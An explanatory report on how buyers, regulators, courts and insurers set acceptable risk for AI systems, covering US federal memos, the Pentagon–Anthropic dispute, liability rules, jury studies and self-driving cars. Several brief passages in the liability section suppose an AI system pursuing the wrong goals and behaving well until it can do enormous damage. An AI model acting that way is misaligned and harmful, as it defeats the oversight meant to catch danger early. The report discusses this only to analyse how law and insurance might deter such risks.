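The network could also buy the cheapest product that meets its specification. If both products meet it, the network picks the cheaper one, even if it saves only a dollar. It doesn't consider the average or the worst-served group at that point, so any caution has to come from the specification.

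### After the network has chosen

Contract terms can change which product a cautious buyer should want. Suppose the variable system's bad year starts with a faulty update in January, and the harm is spread evenly over the year. If the contract lets the network check the system every six months and return to the previous version, a bad year brings 31 harms instead of 60, or 16.5 if the checks are every three months. A buyer with a k of 2 would then score the variable system at −7.5 with six-monthly checks or −4.8 with three-monthly checks, both better than the steady system's −10. This works only if the checks detect the fault and the old version is still available.

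Whoever sets the pass mark for an acceptance test on delivery makes a different trade-off, deciding whether it is worse to accept a weaker system or reject a better one. Suppose the network tests the delivered system on 50 cases involving patients who need an interpreter and sets the pass mark at 43 correct rankings. Alder, which gets 78 percent right in the long run, has about an 11 percent chance of passing by luck, and Birch has about a 2 percent chance of failing. If the network raises the pass mark to 45, Alder's chance of passing drops to about 2 percent, but Birch's chance of failing rises to about 14 percent.

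A product that fails rarely often looks better than it is when its contract comes up for renewal. The variable system has a 73 percent chance of getting through a three-year contract without a bad year, in which case the network would have seen only 2 serious harms a year. A worse product, with a 20 percent annual chance of a bad year, would average 13.6 serious harms a year, more than the steady system's 10, but would still have about an even chance of avoiding a bad year during the contract. A network that renews on past results alone will therefore tend to keep such products until one fails badly.

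### The US federal rules

American federal agencies must follow two memos that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. One, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), covers how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memo lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including patient diagnosis and risk assessment, so triage software in a veterans' hospital would almost certainly count. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing.

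For high-impact AI, agencies must:

- test the system before deployment
- write an impact assessment
- monitor performance and harm
- train the people who operate the system
- provide human oversight
- offer affected people a timely human review and, when appropriate, an appeal
- give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate

Under the memo, someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the impact assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. OMB wants agencies to place this responsibility at "the lowest appropriate level". Because the memo doesn't set an acceptable error rate for any use, in practice the official who signs decides how cautious the agency will be, and two officials with the same test results could decide differently.

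Each agency's Chief AI Officer can waive any of these safeguards for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that the safeguard would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground leaves much to the officer's judgment, and the memo also gives the same officer the job of promoting AI adoption. But the officer can't delegate the decision, must renew each waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it, unless law or government policy prevents this.

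Small, short pilots approved by the Chief AI Officer are exempt from the safeguards, though agencies should still apply them where practicable. People should be able to opt out "when possible", but this would rarely help an unconscious patient in an ambulance.

The memo lets agencies consult the public in many ways, from hearings to a feedback form. But a form that asks patients about their visit would not show whether they would accept a 10 percent chance of a year with 60 harms. FEDmanager's *New White House AI Guidance Focuses on American Products, Reviewing Risk* reports that Taka Ariga, a former AI chief at the federal personnel office, welcomed the focus on consultation but doubted that agencies could carry out the memo after losing AI staff.

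The companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), requires agencies to test products before choosing one, as far as practicable. When agencies run their own tests under the contract, they must use data that resemble real use and that the vendor should not be able to see. Contracts must let agencies check performance regularly, for example every three or six months. The memo also encourages agencies to require vendors to withdraw a new version that performs badly. These terms could make the variable system much safer, but the memo leaves agencies to decide how to weigh average accuracy against rare failures.

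In December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* added rules for language models that require contract terms on bias and a way for staff to report violations. Vendors must also provide test scores for accuracy and bias, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. Agencies will know more about how models fail, but they still have to decide which failures matter most.

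The EU's model contract clauses for AI, which public bodies can use voluntarily, turn many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems into promises from the supplier. A hospital can then enforce those promises itself instead of waiting for a regulator. But the clauses don't put a number on acceptable residual risk either, so a cautious hospital would have to add its own.

### The Pentagon puts speed first

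OMB's two April memos exclude AI in national security systems. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War (2026), published its own AI strategy on 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth tells officials that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't always behave as intended.

Hegseth also wants the department to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this "a primary procurement criterion". A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in statute. The strategy lists testing and certification among possible "blockers". Officials must report monthly on how fast they are deploying AI.

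We can't tell from Hegseth's statement about alignment whether he is bold or cautious. A risk-neutral official could agree with it if she thought delay would cost more lives on average. A very risk-averse official could also agree if the worst outcome she could imagine was losing a war to a country with better AI. Someone who disagreed with both might just think that imperfect alignment is more likely to cause a disaster.

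The 30-day target has a more definite effect, because it limits how much the department can learn before it deploys a model. A fault that appears about once a year at a test site has only an 8 percent chance of appearing in 30 days. Testing at twelve independent sites would raise the chance to about 63 percent. The department plans to give leading models to three million military and civilian staff, so a fault the tests miss could affect many of them at once.

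### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's strategy also requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic had supplied Claude to defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. It agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses, and it refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which excluded it from certain defence work.

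Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic also said that dropping the two limits would contradict its values and founding purpose. Amodei offered to help the department switch suppliers.

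The department held that the military, not a company, should decide how to use its tools within the law. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also said that, during negotiations, Anthropic had expected the department to call it in real time to request an exception to its limits. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military faces operational uncertainty when the supplier of a critical AI system keeps control over lawful uses.

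Two federal courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The court found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The department remained free to choose another supplier, but the court found no lawful basis for the wider penalties.

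On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, a separate designation made under a broader 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't rely on systems "trapped in amber". The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions.

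On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request. Meanwhile, the department has been replacing Claude. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that in September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

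The department's purchasing rules add to the danger that the majority described. The department tests new versions of Claude before approving them, but its 30-day target leaves little time to discover a hidden change. A buyer that updated less often would need to trust its suppliers less.

### Is this a disagreement about risk?

Risk attitude explains only part of the dispute. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons rests on a factual claim about how often Claude makes mistakes and a judgment about how much weight to give the worst ones, so better test results could weaken it. The disagreement over surveillance is mainly about values. Better test results would do little to answer Anthropic's objection there, because a more reliable model would also be better at monitoring people.

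The department said it wanted neither of the uses that Anthropic prohibited. If that was true, the restrictions would have barely constrained it at first, and its refusal was mostly about authority. It could still reasonably worry about borderline cases, or about its needs changing during a war.

The department could also be willing to take risks on alignment while being cautious about suppliers. Hegseth said Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and the department gave them up to avoid the risk of Anthropic interfering during an operation. But other evidence makes it hard to attribute the decision to risk aversion. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, "we are very close here". The California court concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic, which would make the designation a punishment rather than a precaution.

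The appeals court's majority held that balancing the risks of new technology is part of the Secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. This lets the buyer decide how cautious the military should be, but it doesn't mean every supplier must help. A company could refuse to sell for uses it considers too dangerous, and the department could buy from someone else. It is harder to settle what else the government may do to a company that refuses.

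### Caution or fear of blame?

A buyer's choice is weak evidence of their risk attitude, because officials also have careers to protect. Suppose the public blames a hospital manager for harm caused by new software but not for harm caused by nurses working without it. She may keep relying on the nurses, who cause 12 serious harms a year, although the steady system would cause 10. No risk attitude can justify this choice, since the steady system causes fewer harms every year. She might also run one pilot after another, which would let her look innovative without answering for a full deployment.

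Fear of blame can also lead officials to take more risk. A manager who expects to change jobs in two years has an 81 percent chance of leaving before the variable system has a bad year. Defense Department officials face a different pressure, to avoid delays, because a delay would show up immediately in their monthly reports, while a rare failure might not happen until they have left.

The waiver summaries that agencies must publish could help researchers distinguish officials' caution from self-protection. Researchers could check which safeguards officials waive most often, and whether systems with waivers later cause more harm than those without. They could also compare the decisions of officials who are about to leave with those of officials who will still be in charge if a system fails.

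### Buying on the public's behalf

A public hospital has a better claim than a developer to decide how cautious an AI system should be with its patients. The hospital has to pick one product for all of them, it can see the total harm across its wards, and voters can remove the politicians who oversee it. A developer answers mainly to its owners and customers. If patients disagree about how much risk to accept, it seems reasonable for a publicly accountable buyer to decide.

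The main objection is that the people affected by an AI system's errors seldom help buy it. Vought suggests that purchasing teams include specialists in areas such as law, budgets, privacy and civil rights, but does not mention patients or other affected people. A civil rights lawyer can protect patients from discrimination but may not know how many routine errors those patients would accept to avoid a disastrous year.

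Elections also give some of the people at risk no influence. OMB's list of high-impact uses includes risk assessments of foreigners applying for visas or asylum, who can't vote in American elections. Foreign civilians exposed to an autonomous weapon have no vote either, and they are not customers of the company that supplied the model.

Even patients who can vote would struggle to hold the network to account if it never published its scoring rule. They might learn that Alder was the more accurate product on average, but not that it would have lost if the worst-served group had counted for 8 percent of the marks. Publishing the rule before the bids arrive would let patients object in time. Those who need an interpreter might still not get their way, because they are only a tenth of patients and the other nine-tenths are safer with Alder.

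## How much caution do liability and insurance demand?

A patient who had no say in the hospital network's purchase can still sue if the software harms her. That threat gives developers and deployers a reason to take care. How much care they take depends on what the patient has to prove, how much the company can pay, and whether an insurer shares the loss.

### What counts as reasonable care?

In most accident cases, the injured person must prove negligence, meaning that someone took less care than a reasonable person would have. The American judge Learned Hand turned this idea into a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. As Pandya explains in *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, someone who leaves out a precaution is liable if:

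B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the injury and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a court values each serious harm in the triage case at $1 million. A testing service would catch the faulty update behind the variable system's bad year. The update has a 10 percent chance each year of causing 58 extra harms, so the expected loss, P × L, is $5.8 million a year. The network is negligent if it could have bought the service for less than that and didn't.

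The limit would be the same for a precaution that prevented 58 harms spread evenly over ten years, so the formula is risk-neutral about losses. A patients' group with a k of 2 would give the bad year a weight of 0.19 and want the network to pay up to about $11 million for the service. If the service costs $8 million, the network can refuse to buy it without being negligent, even if its patients strongly disagree.

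Markovits's *Tort-Related Risk Costs and the Hand Formula for Negligence* makes the same criticism in economic terms. A precaution usually changes the spread of possible losses as well as their average, and the standard formula ignores the cost of bearing that spread. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, a law review article that uses the formula, accepts the objections that the formula leaves out risk aversion and ignores the rights of people who never consented to the risk.

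Insurance provides a partial defence of neutrality. Berkman Klein Center's *Legal Theory* gives the example of a homeowner with a 1 percent chance of a $10,000 fire. The expected loss is $100, so a device that catches sparks is worth buying at $80 but not at $200. At the higher price, even a cautious homeowner would do better to buy fire insurance, which removes the risk without the device. This defence is much weaker for the triage software, because insurance can only pay a patient money for an injury.

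Hand warned that the terms in such formulas are hard to estimate precisely. A court may have no good estimate of P for a new AI system. In the triage case, setting P at 18 percent instead of 2 percent would raise the limit from about $1.2 million to $10.4 million, a range wide enough to obscure any difference in risk attitude.

### Paying without fault

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) uses the term for rules that remove most defences based on the developer's lack of fault or the victim's own conduct.

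Strict liability differs from negligence mainly in who bears the harm that remains after reasonable precautions. Under negligence, a developer that has met Hand's standard owes nothing for that harm, so patients bear it. Under strict liability, the developer pays for it and has to decide for itself whether another precaution is worth the money. It may decide not to sell the product if the remaining harm would cost it more than the profit.

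A risk-neutral developer with accurate information would take the same precautions under either rule, but a risk-averse one might not. If developers had to pay for every harm in the triage case, a risk-neutral developer would prefer to sell the variable system, while a developer with a k of 2 would prefer to sell the steady one. Patients would receive compensation in both cases, but the developer's risk attitude would determine which system is sold.

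*Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* recommends keeping the negligence rule for harm between people who deal with each other voluntarily, such as a company and its customers. When a third party gets hurt, it would have the law divide the loss according to how much each side contributed to it. Someone living under a delivery drone's flight path could then recover money even if the company had been careful.

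### Two tests for a defective design

Injured people can also claim that a product's design was defective, which American courts judge by two tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, which California calls risk-benefit, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* adds that California juries also consider whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost.

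The tests can favour different triage systems. Suppose a faulty update to the variable system injures a patient. Under the risk-utility test, the developer can point out that the variable system harms fewer people on average than the steady one. The patient can reply that releasing updates to 50 networks at a time would have prevented most of the harm at little cost. Under the consumer-expectations test, she may not need that argument, because a jury could find that no ordinary patient expects one update to injure 60 people.

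By contrast, a patient harmed by one of the steady system's ten routine errors may have trouble under the consumer-expectations test, because ordinary people may well expect occasional errors, since nurses make them too. But under the risk-utility test, the patient can name the variable system as a feasible alternative with a lower average. A developer would therefore have some reason to sell the steady system if it feared only the consumer-expectations test, and the variable system if it feared only the risk-utility test.

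The consumer-expectations test comes closer to adopting the public's risk attitude, but expectations are partly beliefs, which advertising can raise and experience with chatbots that make things up can lower. In Australia, 94 percent of people expect AI to be as safe as flying, and a jury that applied that standard literally would find almost any medical AI defective. The risk-utility test resembles the Hand formula and is roughly risk-neutral, although a jury could give a disaster extra weight when balancing risks against benefits.

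### The tests in court

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the clearest application to an automated system so far. In 2019, a driver in Florida was looking for his phone while his car's Autopilot was on. The car ran through a T-intersection, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and that the car did too little to check whether the driver was paying attention.

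The court found enough evidence for a trial under both tests, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, an account by the defence-side law firm WSHB. A jury could decide that ordinary consumers expect such a system to switch on only where it works, and that stricter limits were a feasible alternative. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla partly responsible and awarded more than $240 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages, which are awarded as punishment on top of compensation. Tesla said it would appeal.

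Before the trial, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) also rejected Tesla's argument that an expert's criticism was unreliable because no industry standard supported it. A product can meet industry standards and still be defective, so a standards committee's choice of acceptable risk doesn't bind a jury, at least in Florida.

It also mattered that the victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes killed the driver. With the blame divided as it was here, a driver would have collected nothing in most states. Tesla therefore has a stronger financial reason to protect pedestrians than inattentive drivers.

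Courts have gone less far with chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let a design-defect claim go ahead. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) reports that the court treated the chatbot as a product for claims about its design rather than the content of its messages. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. *Garcia* settled before anyone decided whether the design was defective.

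In February 2026, a California court brought together several lawsuits against OpenAI as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). The plaintiffs rely on both tests (McGuireWoods, 2025). They allege that ChatGPT was less safe than ordinary consumers expect, and that safer designs were feasible, such as one that reliably ends conversations about self-harm and connects the user to help. Mondaq reported in February that courts had not yet adopted a general theory of when an AI product is defective.

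The National Law Review discusses the defence that nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular piece of programming, so there is no specific design choice to criticise. This defence is more convincing for a single strange answer than for a missing safeguard, because a plaintiff can compare a model with and without a crisis feature even if nobody knows why the model wrote a given sentence. Under the risk-utility test, it may be harder to decide how to count the users who would lose a helpful conversation if the model ended chats about a crisis too readily.

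### Europe's new directive

The EU's new product liability directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects and explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

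A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A recital explains that this means what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what any particular person expects, so one patient's unusual caution or one developer's boldness doesn't change the standard. The standard is therefore close to the consumer-expectations test, but the word "entitled" lets judges reject expectations that are too high or too low.

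The drafters had cases like the faulty triage update in mind. A developer remains responsible for defects caused by updates under its control, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. Courts must also consider how a system's ability to keep learning affects its safety. In most member states, a developer can still escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

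The new directive also removes countries' option to cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect. The 1985 rules allowed a cap of no less than 70 million euros. The change matters for correlated failures, because a developer can no longer count on a cap if an update injures thousands of people.

Bystanders have had particular trouble proving their claims. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) focuses on victims who have no contract with the company and no insurance scheme to turn to, because they have to prove a defect or fault themselves. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

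The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination on its own, so it wouldn't help someone wrongly refused a loan by a bank's AI. Claims against a hospital for using a product carelessly still fall mostly under national law.

### When the firm cannot pay

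All these rules depend on the company being able to pay. Suppose a developer's model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $50 million a year would remove the danger. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so omitting the precaution is negligent under the Hand formula. But if the firm can pay at most $1 billion before it goes bankrupt, its expected liability is only $10 million a year. A risk-neutral firm would therefore skip the precaution and save $40 million a year on average.

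Strict liability wouldn't change this, because the firm would already be liable for negligence. Ordinary caution wouldn't change it either. With a k of 2, the firm would give a 1 percent chance a weight of 1.99 percent and treat its possible loss as worth about $20 million, well below the precaution's $50 million cost. It would buy the precaution only if its k were above 5.1, about twice what Buchak considers reasonable.

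Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Bankruptcy caps the compensation it pays, much as the contract capped the developer's compensation at ten harms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence of this effect from studies of environmental damage, and cites work on oil and gas drillers.

### Three proposed remedies

A government could require the firm to buy insurance. A well-informed insurer covering the full $10 billion would charge about $100 million a year without the precaution and almost nothing with it, so the firm would spend the $50 million. Insurance has to be compulsory because a firm that can't pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against it.

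This works only if the insurer can check that the precaution is in place and estimates the danger fairly well. If it thought the chance was 0.4 percent, it would charge $40 million and the firm would again skip the precaution. If insurers refused to provide cover, requiring it would amount to a ban. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* therefore recommends the model used for nuclear power, where one party bears strict liability up to a limit that insurers can handle. A limit could weaken the incentive to be careful, though bankruptcy already limits what firms pay. In the example, any limit below $5 billion would be too low to make the firm take the precaution.

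In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages that make firms pay in advance for disasters nobody could compensate. A court would award them after a smaller accident that pointed to the larger danger, because ordinary compensation for that accident would do little to deter the disaster. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes such a near miss, in which an AI system's behavior shows that it is pursuing the wrong goals before it can do catastrophic damage.

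In the example, suppose the same fault also has a 10 percent chance each year of causing a near miss that costs victims $10 million. The firm already expects to pay $10 million a year for the disaster, but it ignores the remaining $90 million of expected harm. Adding $900 million in punitive damages for each near miss would raise the firm's expected payments by that $90 million a year, and the firm could barely afford to pay.

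| Rule | Firm's expected annual cost without the $50 million precaution | Does it take the precaution? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary liability, including near misses | $11 million | No |
| Compulsory insurance for $3 billion | about $40 million, plus near misses | No |
| Compulsory insurance for $10 billion | about $100 million, plus near misses | Yes |
| $900 million in punitive damages per near miss | $101 million | Yes |

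If the yearly chance of a near miss were below about 4 percent, the precaution would not be worthwhile for the firm even if each near miss cost it everything it owned. Weil concedes that the scheme can deter large disasters only if they are linked to smaller, more likely ones. If a system behaved well until it could do enormous damage, courts would have no earlier harm to punish.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) also objects that such awards would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Juries would also have to estimate how closely an accident is related to a catastrophe that has never happened, so the awards would be an unreliable guide to which precautions firms should take. The article proposes instead that the government insure the largest risks and charge developers according to the danger, which would involve less litigation. But those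 charges would also have to be accurate, and no government could pay for a disaster that ended civilisation.

Making near misses expensive also gives firms a reason to get rid of the warning signs without doing much about the underlying danger. Weil agrees that they might do this in an online discussion, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would therefore base the award on how far preventing the smaller accidents also reduces the risk of catastrophe. A firm could still try to hide a near miss, especially if nobody was injured and so nobody could sue. A separate duty to report near misses would help, but firms would comply more readily if a report didn't expose them to a $900 million penalty.

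These remedies require no more than risk-neutral caution, since they are designed to make the firm take account of the full $100 million. To apply a k of 2 to public disasters, a legislature would have to base premiums or awards on $199 million.

### What insurers will cover

Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because they didn't mention AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this "silent AI" coverage with the way insurers covered hacking losses by accident twenty years ago, before excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies.

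In 2025, insurers began both to cover AI risks and to seek to exclude them. According to the Financial Times, insurers at Lloyd's of London started selling cover for companies whose AI tools perform worse than expected, and in November AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. In January 2026, the organisation that drafts standard American liability policies introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One, form CG4047, removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation "arising out of" systems that generate text, images, code or other content.

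Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. But a September report, described by Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, found that most insurers' policies still did not address AI. A hospital may not learn whether it has cover until it makes a claim. The exclusion might apply to triage software that writes a note explaining how it ranked patients, but not to software that only ranks them.

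Correlated failure is a large part of the insurers' problem. Lyons gives the example of a miscalibrated vision system that passes a run of faulty goods, so that one mistake produces thousands of identical claims. If an insurer covered a thousand hospital networks that use the variable system, claims would average $7.8 billion a year at $1 million per harm, but a shared faulty update could bring $60 billion in claims in a single year. The insurer must be able to pay those claims, so it will charge more than the average loss or refuse coverage.

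The extra charge can decide which system gets deployed. If an insurer adds more than about 28 percent to the variable system's average loss, the premium exceeds the $10 million that the steady system costs each network for certain. A risk-neutral hospital would then choose the steady system because of its insurer's caution. A blanket exclusion is cruder because it doesn't reward choosing a safer product. Under an exclusion, a hospital that can pay for a disaster will have to be more careful, but one that can't may leave its patients uncompensated.

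Some new companies are trying to price the risk by monitoring AI systems closely. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. Like other short records, Harbor's will measure frequent errors much better than rare faults.

### Do jurors punish doctors who disagree with AI?

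A doctor who uses an AI system also has to consider how a jury would see her decision. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) told 2,000 American adults about a cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy. The doctor had given either the standard dose or an unusual one, and had either followed or rejected the recommendation of the hospital's AI. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

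Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. Their analysis included 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, while American courts use juries. The table gives the average ratings, and higher numbers mean less blame.

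| Group | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | about 6.1 | 5.31 |

Among Americans, the AI's support raised the rating by 1.22 points in 2020 and 0.42 points in 2023, whichever dose the doctor chose. The protection seems to have shrunk, but it was still larger than the 0.29 points doctors gained in 2023 by giving the standard dose. Doctors who received unusual advice got about the same rating whether they accepted or rejected it, so fear of lawsuits gives them little reason to ignore the AI.

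Experiments on missed diagnoses found larger effects. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,300 people who acted as jurors. In a case where a radiologist missed a brain bleed, about 56 percent sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, 50 percent when the AI also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI found it. When the AI also missed the bleed, telling participants how often it wrongly reports a scan as clear reduced the share siding with the patient from 50 percent to about a third.

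Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the same group tested a change in procedure with 282 people. In both versions of the case, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly overruled it. Nearly 75 percent blamed the radiologist who had read the scan once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had also read it before the warning.

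These participants read short descriptions and didn't hear rival experts or deliberate with other jurors, so the percentages may not carry over to real trials. They also judged only cases that had ended in harm. A patient who has an unnecessary scan because her doctor deferred to the AI will seldom sue. If a doctor expects lawsuits only over missed cases, a false alarm does her almost no harm, so she will act on the AI's warning even when she thinks disease is very unlikely. In practice, the alarm threshold that the developer chose then determines how many patients get follow-up tests.

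That is a poor way to set a hospital's level of caution, and it can make failures more correlated, because doctors who are afraid to overrule the same product will repeat its mistakes. A hospital could reduce the pressure by having radiologists read each scan before they see the AI's result, and by keeping records of the AI's errors to show a jury. The extra reading takes time, so the hospital would have to decide how many delayed scans to accept in exchange for independent readings.

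## How was an acceptable level of risk set for self-driving cars?

Courts and insurers mostly deal with an AI system's failures after they happen. With self-driving cars, governments also had to decide in advance how safe is safe enough, a question that researchers, companies and cities have debated publicly for more than a decade. Thoma's example of a car choosing between staying in its lane and changing lanes was hypothetical, but self-driving cars now carry passengers on public streets, among people who never agreed to share the road with them.

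### The case for not waiting

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model of American road deaths by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, two researchers at this policy institute. The model combines assumptions about how quickly people adopt self-driving cars, how quickly the cars improve, how much people drive and whether ordinary cars also become safer. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, including these two:

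| | Release early | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Year the cars reach 80% of miles driven | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the first scenario, the cars are about 90 percent safer than human drivers by 2035. Waiting costs 520,000 lives.

Delaying self-driving cars can lead to more deaths in two ways. The cars reach the roads later, and they may also improve more slowly, because they learn from the miles they drive. Suppose human drivers kill 10,000 people a year, and self-driving cars take over a fifth of the driving for ten years. If the cars are 10 percent safer than people and never improve, they save 200 lives a year, or 2,000 over the decade. If they instead improve steadily with experience, from 10 to 90 percent safer over the same period, they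 save 10,000 lives, four-fifths of them because of learning.

The same reasoning could justify releasing cars that are worse than human drivers. If the cars began 10 percent more dangerous and steadily improved to 90 percent safer, they would kill about 100 extra people in the first year but save a net 8,000 over the decade. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) raises the question of how to trade smaller short-term risks against larger long-term gains. But the people killed in the first year would not be around to benefit in the tenth, and some of them would be pedestrians who never consented to the trade.

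In RAND's model, early release saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios. So however cautious someone is, they have a reason to wait only if they doubt the model's assumptions or care about something other than the total number of deaths.

Some of RAND's assumptions are open to doubt. Waiting does the least harm if companies can improve the cars quickly without putting many on the road, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible. Kalra acknowledged that one crash by a fairly safe car could provoke a backlash that stops the whole industry, and thought the right moment for release was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. RAND's list of factors doesn't include a software fault that makes every car dangerous on the same day. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of a company developing self-driving vehicles, and stated that he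 had no influence on the report.

### How safe do people want the cars to be?

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in China. Some rated the risks of ordinary driving and others those of self-driving cars. Each person saw a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and said how easy each was to accept. The researchers then estimated the level of risk that a given share of each group would accept. For deaths, people implicitly wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and got a similar ratio.

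The ratio compares two stated limits, though, and neither limit is close to the risk people actually live with.

| Deaths per million people a year | South Korea | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual road deaths | 85 | 188 |
| Limit half would accept from human drivers | 10 | 2.1 |
| Limit half would accept from self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |

Koreans drive, even though half of those surveyed gave answers that imply they would not accept ordinary driving unless it became at least eight times safer. A regulator who took the answers literally would require self-driving cars to be 38 times as safe as today's traffic in South Korea and 376 times as safe in China. The ratio of four or five between the limits for the two kinds of car is more useful, because whatever makes people understate one limit probably affects the other too.

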